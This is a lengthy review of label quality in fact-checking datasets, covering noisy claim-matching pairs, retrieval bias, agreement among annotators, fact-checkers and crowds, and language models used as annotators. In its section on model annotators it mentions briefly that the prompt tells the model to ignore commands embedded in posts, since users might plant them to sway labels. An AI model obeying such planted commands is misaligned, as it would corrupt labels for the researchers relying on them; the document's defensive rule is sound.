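### Training that discounts doubtful labels

Even the filtered pairs contain errors, so Hardalov and colleagues let the system adjust its trust in each pair as it learns. Every pair starts with a label of 1, meaning a certain match. From the second round of training on, the label moves towards the model's own score:

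new label = 0.9 × old label + 0.1 × model's score

A pair's influence on training depends on the square of its label. Suppose the model keeps giving a doubtful pair a score of 0.2 and another pair a score of 0.9. After nine updates, their labels are 0.51 and 0.94, so they keep 26% and 88% of their original influence.

Hardalov and colleagues tested their systems on 202 tweets from a separate dataset with manually checked links, so errors in CrowdChecked affected only the training. Their measure gives full credit when the right article comes first and less when it appears lower in the top five. Adjusting the labels raised the score from 82.6 to 83.6, and weighting the pairs by their labels raised it further to 84.3. A system could gain the same 1.7 points by moving the right article from outside the top five to first place for three or four of the 202 tweets. The method may well help, but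 such a small gain on so few tweets is weak evidence that it does.

There is stronger evidence that noisy links are useful at all. A model trained on 27,387 filtered pairs from CrowdChecked scored 80.8, slightly higher than the 79.2 scored by a model trained on 999 manually checked pairs. Training on both sets in turn gave 83.1.

Discounting is flawed because the model cannot distinguish wrong pairs from correct ones it has not yet learned to recognize. The tweet about H1N1 and the fact-check about swine flu are a correct match, but a model that has not learned that both names refer to the same virus will give the pair a low score. Training then reduces the influence of an example that could have helped the model learn this.

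### When a retriever chooses what people see

Letting software select the pairs for annotation saves a lot of reading, but the labels then favour systems that search in a similar way. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*. They collected 1,196 queries about Wikipedia, such as a request for the names of First World War camouflage artists, and tried to label every relevant passage. A language model did most of the labelling, and human raters agreed with it on 84.7% of a sample. Queries had an average of 50 relevant passages each, so the researchers could hide most of the labels and see what changed.

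Researchers ranked 12 retrieval systems using all the labels, then again using only one labelled passage per query. When they picked that passage at random, 3.2% of pairs of systems were ranked in the wrong order. This rose to 19.2% when they used the first relevant passage that one of the retrieval systems found. One word-based system ranked first among the remaining systems when BM25 chose the passages, but last when certain meaning-based systems chose them.

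Rassin and colleagues found that adding labels brought the rankings closer to the full result. When systems differed clearly, labeling about 20% of the relevant passages reduced the error rate to roughly 10%. When systems were similar in quality, almost all the relevant passages had to be labeled. These percentages come from Wikipedia passages and may not hold exactly for fact-checks. But the leading entries in competitions are often separated by a point or less, and incomplete labels are least reliable when scores are that close.

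One partial solution is to have people judge what the competing systems return. After *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a competition in checking claims against Wikipedia, volunteers labelled evidence that the systems had submitted. From 1,003 annotations covering 618 claims, they identified 308 new sets of evidence. More of the evidence they labelled came from high-scoring systems, so a correct passage that only a low-scoring system had found was less likely to get a label. The fuller labels for MultiClaim have a similar limit because they include only what six systems returned. A new system would still get no credit for a match that all six missed.

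Of Arora and colleagues' 916 matching pairs, 153 turned up only in the word search, 366 only in a search by meaning, and 397 in both. With the word search alone, their annotators would have seen 550 of these matches and missed the other 40%. The search by meaning was also limited, because it covered only the 1,000 posts per claim that BM25 ranked highest. As they point out, a post may mention Google when the note refers to its parent company, Alphabet, or place an incident in North London when the note names the street. Posts like these could fall outside the 1,000 and never reach an annotator.

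The same limit affects the recall of Arora and colleagues' own system, which recovered 635 of 906 posts known to have a matching note, or 70.1%. They acknowledge that this overstates its recall on the full stream, since similar search methods had found those 906 posts. The search stages lost only nine posts, while the language model that made the final decision lost 262. The small search loss is weak evidence that searching is almost a solved problem, because posts that are hard to find by searching were unlikely to be among the 906.

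They repeated the test with a different company's model for comparing meanings, and recall was almost the same, at 69.3%. This does not remove the bias, because the 906 posts were the same. A more independent check needs matches that people found without a retriever, which fact-checkers' links can supply. In MultiClaim, the nine links that all six systems missed are known only because a fact-checker had already recorded them.

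## Agreement on what is worth checking and what is true

Annotators also have trouble agreeing on whether a claim deserves checking and whether it is true, and so do professional fact-checkers.

### Whether a claim deserves checking

Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, asked annotators seven questions about widely shared tweets from March 2020. The first was whether the tweet contained a verifiable factual claim. If it did, annotators used five-point scales to rate how likely it was to contain false information, how much it would interest the public and how harmful it was. They then decided whether a professional fact-checker should verify it, choosing from "no need to check", "too trivial to check", "yes, not urgent", "yes, very urgent" and "not sure". For the last two questions, annotators judged what kind of harm the tweet might do to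 society and whether a government body should pay attention to it.

The pilot covered 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets. Between two and five annotators independently labelled each batch of 25 to 50 tweets, then discussed their disagreements, and all the authors met to settle the rest. Fleiss' kappa was over 0.9 for whether a tweet contained a factual claim, between 0.4 and 0.5 for the three ratings, and 0.8 for whether a fact-checker was needed.

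The 0.8 agreement is surprising because, under the guidelines, annotators were supposed to base that answer on the three ratings, on which they agreed much less. Part of the gap may arise because Fleiss' kappa counts "probably harmful" and "definitely harmful" as a complete disagreement. Annotators could also reach the same answer for different reasons, one because a tweet seemed false and another because it seemed dangerous. And since they discussed every small batch, they may have developed shared habits that aren't in the guidelines.

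Cheema, Hakimov and colleagues (2022), in *MM-Claims*, started from a similar definition of a factual claim and applied it to 3,400 tweets about Covid-19, climate change and technology, all with pictures. They counted a claim as check-worthy if it was harmful, urgent or breaking news, or "up-to-date", meaning that it referred to a recent official document. Three of nine graduate students labelled each tweet in the training data, and three of four researchers labelled each tweet in the test data.

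Krippendorff's alpha for the choice between "not a claim", "claim but not check-worthy" and "check-worthy" was 0.39 among the students and 0.47 among the researchers. Alpha for whether a tweet contained a claim at all was still only 0.53 and 0.57, respectively, far below what Alam and colleagues report. The material was harder to label because a picture can add a claim of its own, and Cheema and colleagues also counted factual claims inside opinions.

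For 320 of the 3,400 tweets, the three annotators each gave a different answer about check-worthiness or the picture's relevance. When they split three ways on check-worthiness, the tweet was labelled "claim but not check-worthy", because two of them had seen a claim but only one had thought it worth checking. The rule is sensible, but it makes some of the most disputed tweets look clearly not check-worthy.

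An agreement score can also leave out disagreement about what the claims are. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, had three linguists label the same 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament as "worth checking", "not worth checking" or "not a factual proposition" (a question, for example). Cohen's kappa, averaged over the three pairs of annotators, was 0.58, but Goldin and colleagues calculated it only for the 65 sentences in which all three had identified the same claims. All three gave the same answer for 37 of those 65 sentences (57%), so they agreed on both the claims and their check-worthiness in 37 of the original 100.

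### Why harm, urgency and public interest resist a shared rule

The three projects would not always choose the same claims. Goldin and colleagues give "There are 700,000 pensioners in the State of Israel" as an example of a claim worth checking. It is neither an attack on anyone nor breaking news, so it would probably need a recent official source to qualify under the definition in MM-Claims. Alam and colleagues might consider it too trivial for a professional to check. Their example of a trivial claim compares the populations of China and Italy, which anyone can look up.

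Harm is difficult to judge because it often depends on whether the claim is true, which nobody has checked yet. A tweet recommending a cure is dangerous if the cure fails and valuable if it works, and Alam and colleagues point out that a platform might want to remove it in the first case and promote it in the second. An annotator who rates the harm must therefore guess whether the claim is true and how many people will act on the advice. Datasets also define harm differently. In MM-Claims, a claim is harmful if it attacks a person, organisation or community, whereas the "very urgent" option in the Covid-19 schema requires immediate harm to a large number of people.

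The urgency of checking a claim changes with time. In practice rounds for MM-Claims, annotators mislabelled claims that had since become widely known to be true or false, so the team told them to judge each tweet as of the day it appeared, the same rule as in QCRI's tutorial. Annotators labelling an early pandemic tweet still have to set aside what happened next, and some will do so better than others.

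Whether a claim is of public interest depends on which public the annotator has in mind. A rumour about a hospital closing may matter a great deal in one town and not at all elsewhere. Alam and colleagues' annotators thought that 79% of the tweets with a factual claim were of general interest, which is unsurprising because the team had collected only tweets with at least 500 retweets. In a sample like this, asking about public interest does little to separate the claims that urgently need checking from the rest.

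Even if annotators agreed perfectly on each criterion, they could still disagree about how to combine them. MM-Claims requires a claim to meet only one. The Covid-19 guidelines describe a check-worthy claim as one that is probably false, of public interest "and/or" harmful, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh the criteria. A claim that interests millions of people but is harmless and probably true could be labelled check-worthy or not. Alam and colleagues recorded the criteria separately, which lets a health desk give more weight to harm and an election desk to public interest, but their annotators agreed only moderately on the separate ratings.

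### How three datasets got their verdict labels

Verdict labels have a firmer basis, because annotators can point to evidence. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, used an unusually careful procedure for 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations:

1. An annotator reads the fact-check, extracts the main claim and adds any context it needs to make sense on its own.
2. Another annotator turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answers them with evidence from the web and chooses a verdict. The fact-check itself does not count as evidence.
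3. A further annotator, who has not seen the fact-check, chooses a verdict from the questions and answers alone.
4. If the two verdicts differ, different annotators repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. If the verdicts still differ, the team drops the claim.

The third step exists because people who have read a fact-check tend to overestimate what their evidence proves. In this step, many claims that the first annotator had marked as supported or refuted were labelled "not enough evidence". About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed a second round.

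To measure agreement, new annotators collected evidence and chose verdicts for 100 of the claims. Randolph's kappa was 0.619, which means that two annotators chose the same one of the four possible verdicts about 71% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the same labels was 0.503. Agreement on fact-checked claims in general is probably lower than both scores suggest, because the 100 claims came from the finished dataset, which excludes claims on which annotators had twice reached different verdicts.

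Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) built a Czech dataset, CTKFacts, with 163 journalism students. The students wrote claims based on news agency reports, altered them, for example by negating or generalising them, and then judged claims against the agency's archive. Agreement was 0.564 by Krippendorff's alpha and, for a 7.5% sample of the claims, 0.63 by Fleiss' kappa. The researchers then reread every pair of conflicting labels, removed 835 faulty annotations and reached "full agreement" in the cleaned dataset. Because they resolved every conflict themselves, this is not evidence that other annotators would agree.

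*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* describes *JSFactCheckBench*, a 2026 dataset of 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts in Japan. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten web pages from a list of approved sites. Each claim has a reference date, so its label stays meaningful if the facts change. Agreement on the relabelled claims was 94%, compared with 71% in AVeriTeC, but the *JSFactCheckBench* annotators were given the evidence, whereas AVeriTeC's had to find it.

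### Between "refuted" and "not enough evidence"

An annotator who finds nothing to support a claim can easily conclude that it is false. This was the most common mistake in CTKFacts. In one example, a report says that Prague has opened a new cinema, and the annotator marks the claim that Prague has opened a new museum as refuted, though the city could have opened both. Correcting such mistakes and others changed the balance of the dataset:

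| Verdict | Claims before cleaning | Claims after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,464 | 1,422 |
| Refuted | 849 | 720 |
| Not enough information | 803 | 955 |

"Refuted" lost 15% of its claims, while "not enough information" gained 19%. A study that used the original labels would have counted noticeably more false claims.

Datasets also differ in how much annotators may infer. Ullrich and colleagues did not let students rely on outside knowledge when judging claims. A report about a new opera house in Copenhagen therefore does not support the claim that Denmark has a new opera house, unless another passage places Copenhagen in Denmark. AVeriTeC lets annotators use common sense. Suppose the claim is that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the figure in the evidence is 33% on 31 January. Schlichtkrull and colleagues would let an annotator reason that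 such a jump in one day is unlikely, which favours "refuted". A stricter reader would choose "not enough evidence" because there is no figure for 1 February.

A lack of evidence can count as support. One claim in the Japanese dataset is that the national weather agency has *not* announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. Under the guidelines, annotators should label such a claim "supported" if none of the pages mentions an announcement. This is reasonable for an agency that publishes its forecasts, but the label depends on whether the search would have found an announcement if there had been one.

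The label "not enough evidence" describes the search as well as the claim. The Czech students had about three minutes to find evidence, and someone with an hour might have found a report that settled the matter. In news archives, the date of the evidence also matters. A past quotation saying that Janet Reno would join the US cabinet may or may not support the claim that she was a member, depending on who said it and what happened afterwards.

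AVeriTeC's fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", applies when sources contradict each other, when a claim omits important evidence, or when a true claim misleads because context is missing. The dataset gives this verdict to the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years, partly because the claim gives no specific years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but an estimate for 2018 showed carbon dioxide emissions rising by 3.4%. An annotator could also defend "supported", since emissions did fall over the decade and the sources do not contradict each other.

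Only 6% to 8% of AVeriTeC's claims have the "conflicting" label, so even poor agreement on it would hardly lower the overall score.

### The scores side by side

| Task | Possible answers | Annotators | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues: factual claim | Yes, no, can't judge | 2–5 per batch | Fleiss' kappa | Over 0.9 |
| Alam and colleagues: falsehood, public interest, harm | Five-point scales | 2–5 per batch | Fleiss' kappa | 0.4–0.5 |
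| Alam and colleagues: needs a fact-checker | No need, too trivial, not urgent, very urgent, not sure | 2–5 per batch | Fleiss' kappa | 0.8 |
| Cheema and colleagues: check-worthiness | Not a claim, not check-worthy, check-worthy | 3 per tweet, from 9 students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 |
| Cheema and colleagues: check-worthiness | Same | 3 per tweet, from 4 researchers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
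| Goldin and colleagues: check-worthiness | Worth checking, not worth checking, not factual | 3 linguists | Cohen's kappa, average of pairs | 0.58 |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues: verdict | Supported, refuted, conflicting, not enough evidence | Workers from a labelling company | Randolph's kappa; Fleiss' kappa | 0.619; 0.503 |
| Ullrich and colleagues: verdict | Supported, refuted, not enough information | 163 journalism students | Krippendorff's alpha; Fleiss' kappa on a sample | 0.564; 0.63 |
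| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*: verdict | Supported, refuted, not enough information, unevaluable | Final label and 2 new annotators | Raw agreement of all three | 94% |

These scores cannot be used to rank the projects. The two AVeriTeC scores come from the same labels, yet they differ by more than the scores of several projects differ from each other. The projects also removed different kinds of difficult items before measuring agreement. Comparisons within one project are safer. Two projects asked first whether a tweet contained a claim and then whether it deserved checking, and in both, agreement was lower on the second question.

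### Whether professional fact-checkers agree

Many datasets take their verdicts directly from published fact-checks, so the reliability of their labels depends on whether another organisation would have reached the same conclusion. Before researchers can measure agreement between two organisations' verdicts, they have to decide which fact-checks are about the same claim, a problem known as claim matching.

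Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, treated PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker as two annotators and matched their fact-checks of presidential candidates' statements by hand. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but less well in the middle of the scale, often because a politician had used ambiguous language. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and "little agreement". Poynter (2017) called the study's conclusions imperfect but accepted that assigning a rating is an editorial rather than a scientific method, and that editors' standards may drift over time.

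Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Snopes and PolitiFact. They compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. Software paired two articles if the summaries of their claims had enough words in common, with rare words counting for more. Lee and colleagues had set the threshold using Lim's hand-labelled pairs. They found a match for 749 Snopes claims, 6.4% of the total, and the ratings were identical for 521 of these, or 69.6%. They then read the other 228 to see why the ratings differed:

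| Reason | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes uses more kinds of rating | 98 | "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" have no equivalent at PolitiFact |
| Different focus | 59 | Snopes rated a 21% pay rise for Congress "False"; PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen |
| Different claims | 57 | One article asks whether five people died in the Capitol riot, the other whether only one person died that day |
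| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX's Covid vaccination "Unproven"; PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | A statement by the politician Ben Carson |

Lee and colleagues count only the last case as a real conflict and conclude that agreement is high. This overstates agreement, because a difference in focus is still a difference of judgement if it changes the rating. Without the 57 mistaken pairs, the ratings were the same for 521 of 692 claims, or 75%. Even this may be too high. The researchers reread only the pairs with different ratings, so some of the 521 may also be about different claims that both happened to be false, which is quite likely when most fact-checks end in "False" or "Mostly False". Matching by shared words also favours rumours that circulate in a fixed form over political arguments that each speaker words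 differently.

Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other over Carson because they disagreed about what he had claimed. In a 2014 column, he wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants caught voting. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and chose "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and chose "Mostly False".

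*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) used stricter rules to pair statements that Donald Trump made as president. Two of the researchers searched a *Washington Post* database of 30,573 false or misleading statements for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. A pair had to share a phrase of about two to five words, concern the same topic and have dates no more than three days apart. They found 77.4% of the 513. The overlap is much greater than Lim's one in ten, mainly because the *Post* had tried to cover everything Trump said.

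The two organisations agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were, and almost completely on whether they were deceptive. Much of the near-complete agreement is due to the study's design, because the database contains no statements that the *Post* considered true. Some of the missing 22.6% may be statements that the *Post* examined and accepted. Markowitz and colleagues searched separately, word for word, for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", but this search would miss any that the *Post* had transcribed differently.

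Agreement may also depend on the topic. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. They also report that Amazeen found consistent verdicts on political advertisements from 2008 and 2012.

The small overlap in the claims that organisations check suggests that professionals also differ on check-worthiness, though a newsroom with few staff has good reason to skip a claim already checked elsewhere. Their stated criteria do differ. According to Markowitz and colleagues, PolitiFact considers whether a statement is significant, might mislead and is likely to be repeated. Snopes chooses claims mainly by reader interest, and FactCheck.org usually drops a claim once it appears to be true. About 29% of the Snopes fact-checks that Lee and colleagues examined ended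 in "True" or "Mostly True", compared with 11% at PolitiFact. If a dataset treats one organisation's choices as check-worthy and everything else as unworthy, software trained on it would therefore learn that organisation's priorities.

### Whether crowds can judge truth

Online workers are cheaper than professional fact-checkers, but studies conflict on how well they do the job. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, list how often crowds and experts agreed on whether a claim was true or false. Agreement was 57% in Roitero and colleagues (2020), 58% in Soprano and colleagues (2021) and 63% in Draws and colleagues (2022), but 83% in Allen and colleagues (2021) and 84% in an earlier study by La Barbera's group. Guessing would give 50% if half the claims were true.

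Part of the conflict probably comes from differences between the tasks. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 180 statements by US and Australian politicians, with ten workers per statement. For each statement, workers rated its overall truthfulness and seven separate qualities, such as precision, completeness and the speaker's trustworthiness. They also answered a question about confidence and had to find a web page to justify their rating. Each worker judged 11 statements, giving 99 ratings in total. Draws and colleagues used much the same task with new statements and even more questionnaires. Allen and colleagues asked a politically balanced crowd about news headlines.

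Soprano and colleagues nevertheless describe the crowd's judgements as reliable. That description is compatible with a score of 58% if the crowd's average ratings rise with the experts' but still put many statements on the wrong side of the cutoff between true and false.

In the newer study, La Barbera and colleagues tried to improve on the results of two earlier studies by simplifying the task. They recruited 200 US workers from a different platform, Prolific, raised the pay, removed three questionnaires and split each judgement into separate steps. Ten workers judged each of 120 PolitiFact statements from 2022. They agreed with the experts significantly more than the workers in the two earlier studies had. The cause could be the platform, the pay, the shorter task or the newer statements, since all of these changed at once, and La Barbera and colleagues say they did not try to separate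 them.

The experts' ratings are also a doubtful standard for statements in the middle of the truth scale. To calculate accuracy, La Barbera and colleagues count "half true" as true and "mostly false" as false. A third of their statements have one of these two ratings, and Lim found less agreement among professionals in this part of the scale. Markowitz and colleagues count "half true" as deceptive, and Lee and colleagues keep middle ratings separate from true and false. A worker who calls a half-true statement misleading would therefore be wrong under La Barbera and colleagues' rule but right under Markowitz and colleagues' rule.

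### Politics, knowledge and habits of thought

Workers' politics affect their judgements. According to Soprano and colleagues, the earlier study by La Barbera's group found that workers' political background strongly affected how well they judged political statements. In a study of Birdwatch, the programme that became Community Notes, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that users were more likely to assess tweets negatively if they disagreed with the poster politically. Politics may affect match labels too, because an annotator who dislikes a politician may be quicker to see a false claim implied in the politician's post.

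Professionals may also be biased. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research by Barnoy and Reich (2019) in which journalists found claims from male sources more credible than claims from female sources, and warn that their dataset inherits any such bias. Markowitz and colleagues also examined fact-checks from President Biden's first 100 days and found no evidence that political ideology explained which statements organisations chose to check.

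Draws and colleagues found that workers generally rated statements as more truthful than experts did and showed other signs of biased thinking. They also gave workers cognitive reflection tests, short puzzles with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. The scores did not correlate significantly with how well workers judged the statements, so selecting workers by such a test would be unlikely to help much. Generous ratings may be fairly common among non-experts. Soprano and colleagues cite a small study of 20 documents about vaccines in which experts also gave lower ratings than the crowd.

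Balancing a group politically can cancel out opposing biases, but not shared ones. If Republicans rate a Democrat's statement one step too low and Democrats rate it one step too high, the average of an equal mix is right. If both groups rate it one step too high, as the findings of Draws and colleagues suggest they might, the average is too high as well. The 83% that Allen and colleagues achieved shows that a balanced crowd can do well, but not that balance was the reason. In La Barbera and colleagues' improved study, 47.5% of the workers considered themselves Democrats and only 22% Republicans, so a crowd can become more accurate without being balanced. A more accurate crowd can still favour one party, however.

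Requiring workers to search for evidence does not guarantee accuracy either. Soprano and colleagues and Draws and colleagues both provided a search engine, and their crowds scored 58% and 63%. These figures do not measure how the same workers would have done without one. Searching can also make a crowd look more capable than it is. La Barbera and colleagues cite work by Zhao and Naaman (2023) in which crowds were about as accurate as professionals but often relied on what professionals had already published. A crowd that finds an existing fact-check is not judging the claim independently, but it may still be useful to a platform, because claim matching aims to find such fact-checks.

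Finer scales have not helped much. Roitero and colleagues found similar levels of agreement across several scales, and the earlier study by La Barbera's group found that workers preferred scales with fewer options. Combining Soprano and colleagues' seven qualities did little to improve predictions of the experts' verdicts. These qualities are mainly useful for explaining disagreements. If two workers give a statement different overall ratings but both call it accurate and incomplete, they probably agree on the facts and differ over how much the missing context matters. If they disagree about accuracy, they need to compare their evidence.

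## Language models as annotators

Language models cost even less than online workers. Arora and colleagues report a price of about half a cent per pair for GPT-5.6 Sol, so labeling all 11,900 of their pairs with it would cost about $55.

Researchers use a model as an annotator by turning their guidelines into a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each item. Arora and colleagues' prompt repeats the definition their human annotators used and adds a list of cases where a note does not apply. The original X post, the Community Note and the new Bluesky post follow in separate, marked blocks. The model returns "true" or "false" with a reason of at most 20 words, and the researchers compare its answers with the human labels.

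Some of the instructions would be unnecessary for people. The model must ignore any commands inside the posts, because a user could write one there to influence the label. Other instructions tell the model not to apply a correction of one event to another, but also not to require identical wording. Arora and colleagues' annotators could draw on their discussions of hundreds of disputed pairs as well as the written rules, while a model has only the rules, much like an outside annotator who joins after the discussions.

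### One prompt, three thresholds

Arora and colleagues gave this prompt to three models and tested them on 300 pairs, half of which were matches. The annotators had already settled any disagreements about these pairs. Each wrongly accepted pair lowers a model's precision, and each missed match lowers its recall.

| Model | Pairs labelled "match" | Precision | Recall | Wrongly accepted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
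| GPT-5 Nano | 176 | 75.6% | 88.7% | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 137 | 87.6% | 80.0% | 17 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 96.0% | 64.7% | 4 | 53 |

Nano and Sol agreed with the human labels almost equally often, on 240 and 243 of the 300 pairs, but Nano labelled 75 more pairs as matches. Both models had the same guidelines, so choosing between them amounts to choosing between a loose and a strict definition of a match. Arora and colleagues chose Sol because a wrongly accepted pair puts a note under a post it does not fit. A newsroom that wants to find every possible repeat might prefer Nano.

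The models also differ in skill. Luna agreed with the human labels on 253 pairs, more than either of the others. With some models, researchers can adjust strictness separately. Vykopal and colleagues used openly available models that output the probability of each answer, so they could vary how probable "Yes" had to be before a pair counted as relevant. A higher cutoff removes more irrelevant pairs but loses more relevant ones.

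The differences between the models would be larger in the full dataset, where only 7.7% of pairs match. If the 150 non-matches in the test were typical, Nano would label about 3,960 of the 11,900 pairs as matches, Luna about 1,980 and Sol about 890. The final human labels contain 916 matches. Sol's total would be close to the human total only because about 290 wrong matches would nearly offset about 320 missed ones.

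### Mistaking a shared topic for a shared claim

Arora and colleagues inspected the errors and found that the smaller models more often accepted a note merely because it was on the same topic as the post, or because one text followed from the other. Vykopal and colleagues had already found topic confusion in seven open models from around 2024. They reviewed 420 wrong answers, 20 for each model in each of three set-ups, and attributed around 65% to a shared topic. This confusion was especially common with Covid-19 and vaccination, and when both texts credited a statement to the same person.

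That percentage is a share of the errors, not of all the labels, and the choice of pairs probably raised it. Search software had paired each post with fact-checked claims that resembled it, and 84% of the pairs did not match. This gave the models far more chances to make this mistake than a random sample of pairs would have.

The wording of the prompt also affects how accurately a model labels. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, showed models ten pairs of claims marked as matching or not, without defining a match, and had the models write prompts for the task. They then tested the prompts on 1,000 other pairs. A small model, Llama 3 8B, labelled 94.3% of them correctly with one prompt and 61% with another.

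The better prompt has the model judge whether two statements describe "the same event, topic, or idea". A model that followed this wording literally would match any two claims on the same topic. The prompt can score 94.3% only if few of the non-matching test pairs share a topic, or if the model relied more on the ten examples than on the wording. In either case, the score is a poor guide to how the prompt would perform on pairs like those of Vykopal and colleagues.

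Other prompts required the two statements to be consistent with each other, which conflicts with the human labels. In one pair, the first claim is that Netflix would keep *Friends* through 2019, and the second is that it would drop the series after 2018. The human label is "match" because the same evidence settles both. Two models rejected the pair because the claims contradict each other. They applied their prompts correctly, but the prompts contained a wrong definition that no person had written.

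### Agreement with itself, with other models and with people

Zhang and colleagues, who looked for comments on X that correct a misleading post, measured several kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse:

| Who agreed with whom | Kappa |
|---|---|
| A model with itself, asked twice (average of four models) | 0.88 |
| Four models with each other | 0.64 |
| Each model with the students' combined label | 0.50 to 0.66 |
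| The students with each other, before and after discussion | 0.43, then 0.61 |

The first score measures only consistency, so a model that always mistook a shared topic for a shared claim would score 1. Even a score of 0.88 leaves some randomness. If about 16% of comments are corrections, the share that one of the models later labeled as corrections in a larger sample, then roughly 3% of the labels changed when the researchers asked again.

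The second score is lower because the models differ in where they set the cutoff between labels, and it too can be high when all the models are wrong. Only the third score compares the models with people. Claude 4.5 scored highest, at 0.66, followed by Gemini 3 at 0.60, GPT-5 at 0.54 and DeepSeek 3.2 at 0.50.

The researchers compared Claude with the combined answer of eight students, but they compared the students with one another, so Claude's higher score (0.66, against 0.61 for the students) does not show that it labels comments better than a student does. Combining answers cancels out some individual slips, so a typical student would probably also agree better with the group than with another student. A fair comparison would measure how well each student agrees with the other seven and how well Claude agrees with the same seven.

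Without a comparison to human agreement, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a difficult question. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), 12 models labeled whether claims were worth checking. The best reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.365 with the first human annotator, or 0.483 when the researchers merged the two labels for claims not worth checking. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers call 0.483 comparable to human agreement, but the human figure comes from a different dataset.

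### The same model, different people

A model's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three models judge whether YouTube videos supported the claims for which an AI search system had cited them. Two people then labelled some of the claims:

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
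|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

Each model agreed with the second annotator 5 to 12 percentage points more often than with the first. The annotators may have had different standards, but they also labelled different claims, and the first annotator's claims may have been harder. On 49 claims that both labelled, the two annotators agreed 87.8% of the time.

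All three models agreed with annotator 2 on at least 90% of the sampled claims, but they differed widely on the study's main question, how many claims lacked support. They labeled between 3.7% and 18.7% of the 11,943 claims in the full collection as unsupported. One reason is that the sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected, whereas most claims in the full collection were supported. A slightly stricter standard has little effect on the results in a balanced sample, but it can multiply the number of claims labeled unsupported when few actually are.

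*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares two groups of people who rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles, so different items cannot explain a difference between the groups. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five online workers. Each worker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other workers' ratings, so the workers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the workers' ratings no better than the model's scores did.

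The two groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. A report that the model "agrees with humans" would be true of only one group. Whether journalists or crowd workers assign match labels could matter in the same way, particularly if the guidelines require them to judge what would mislead a reasonable reader.

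### When models share their mistakes

Researchers often ask several models and trust a label more when they agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs of AI-written answers for which the better answer was known. They express the value of a group of models as an equivalent number of fully independent ones:

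effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Five open models, each with two styles of prompt, counted as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although the three come from different companies, they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

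If two models are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, fewer than 1% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 5% will be, so the second model still helps, but much less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues did not study claim matching, where the correlation could be higher or lower, though several models are known to make the same mistake of topic confusion.

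One remedy is to have a person settle the cases on which models disagree. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) did this for 800 statements that reviewers had made about scientific papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged how far a statement was supported, once from the discussion between reviewers and authors and once from the paper itself. Choosing from four labels, they agreed on 60.0% of statements when using the discussion and 57.4% when using the paper. A person who did not know which model had given which label then decided the rest. That person agreed with GPT-5-mini in about 49% of these disputes, with Claude in 40% to 43%, and with neither in about one in ten.

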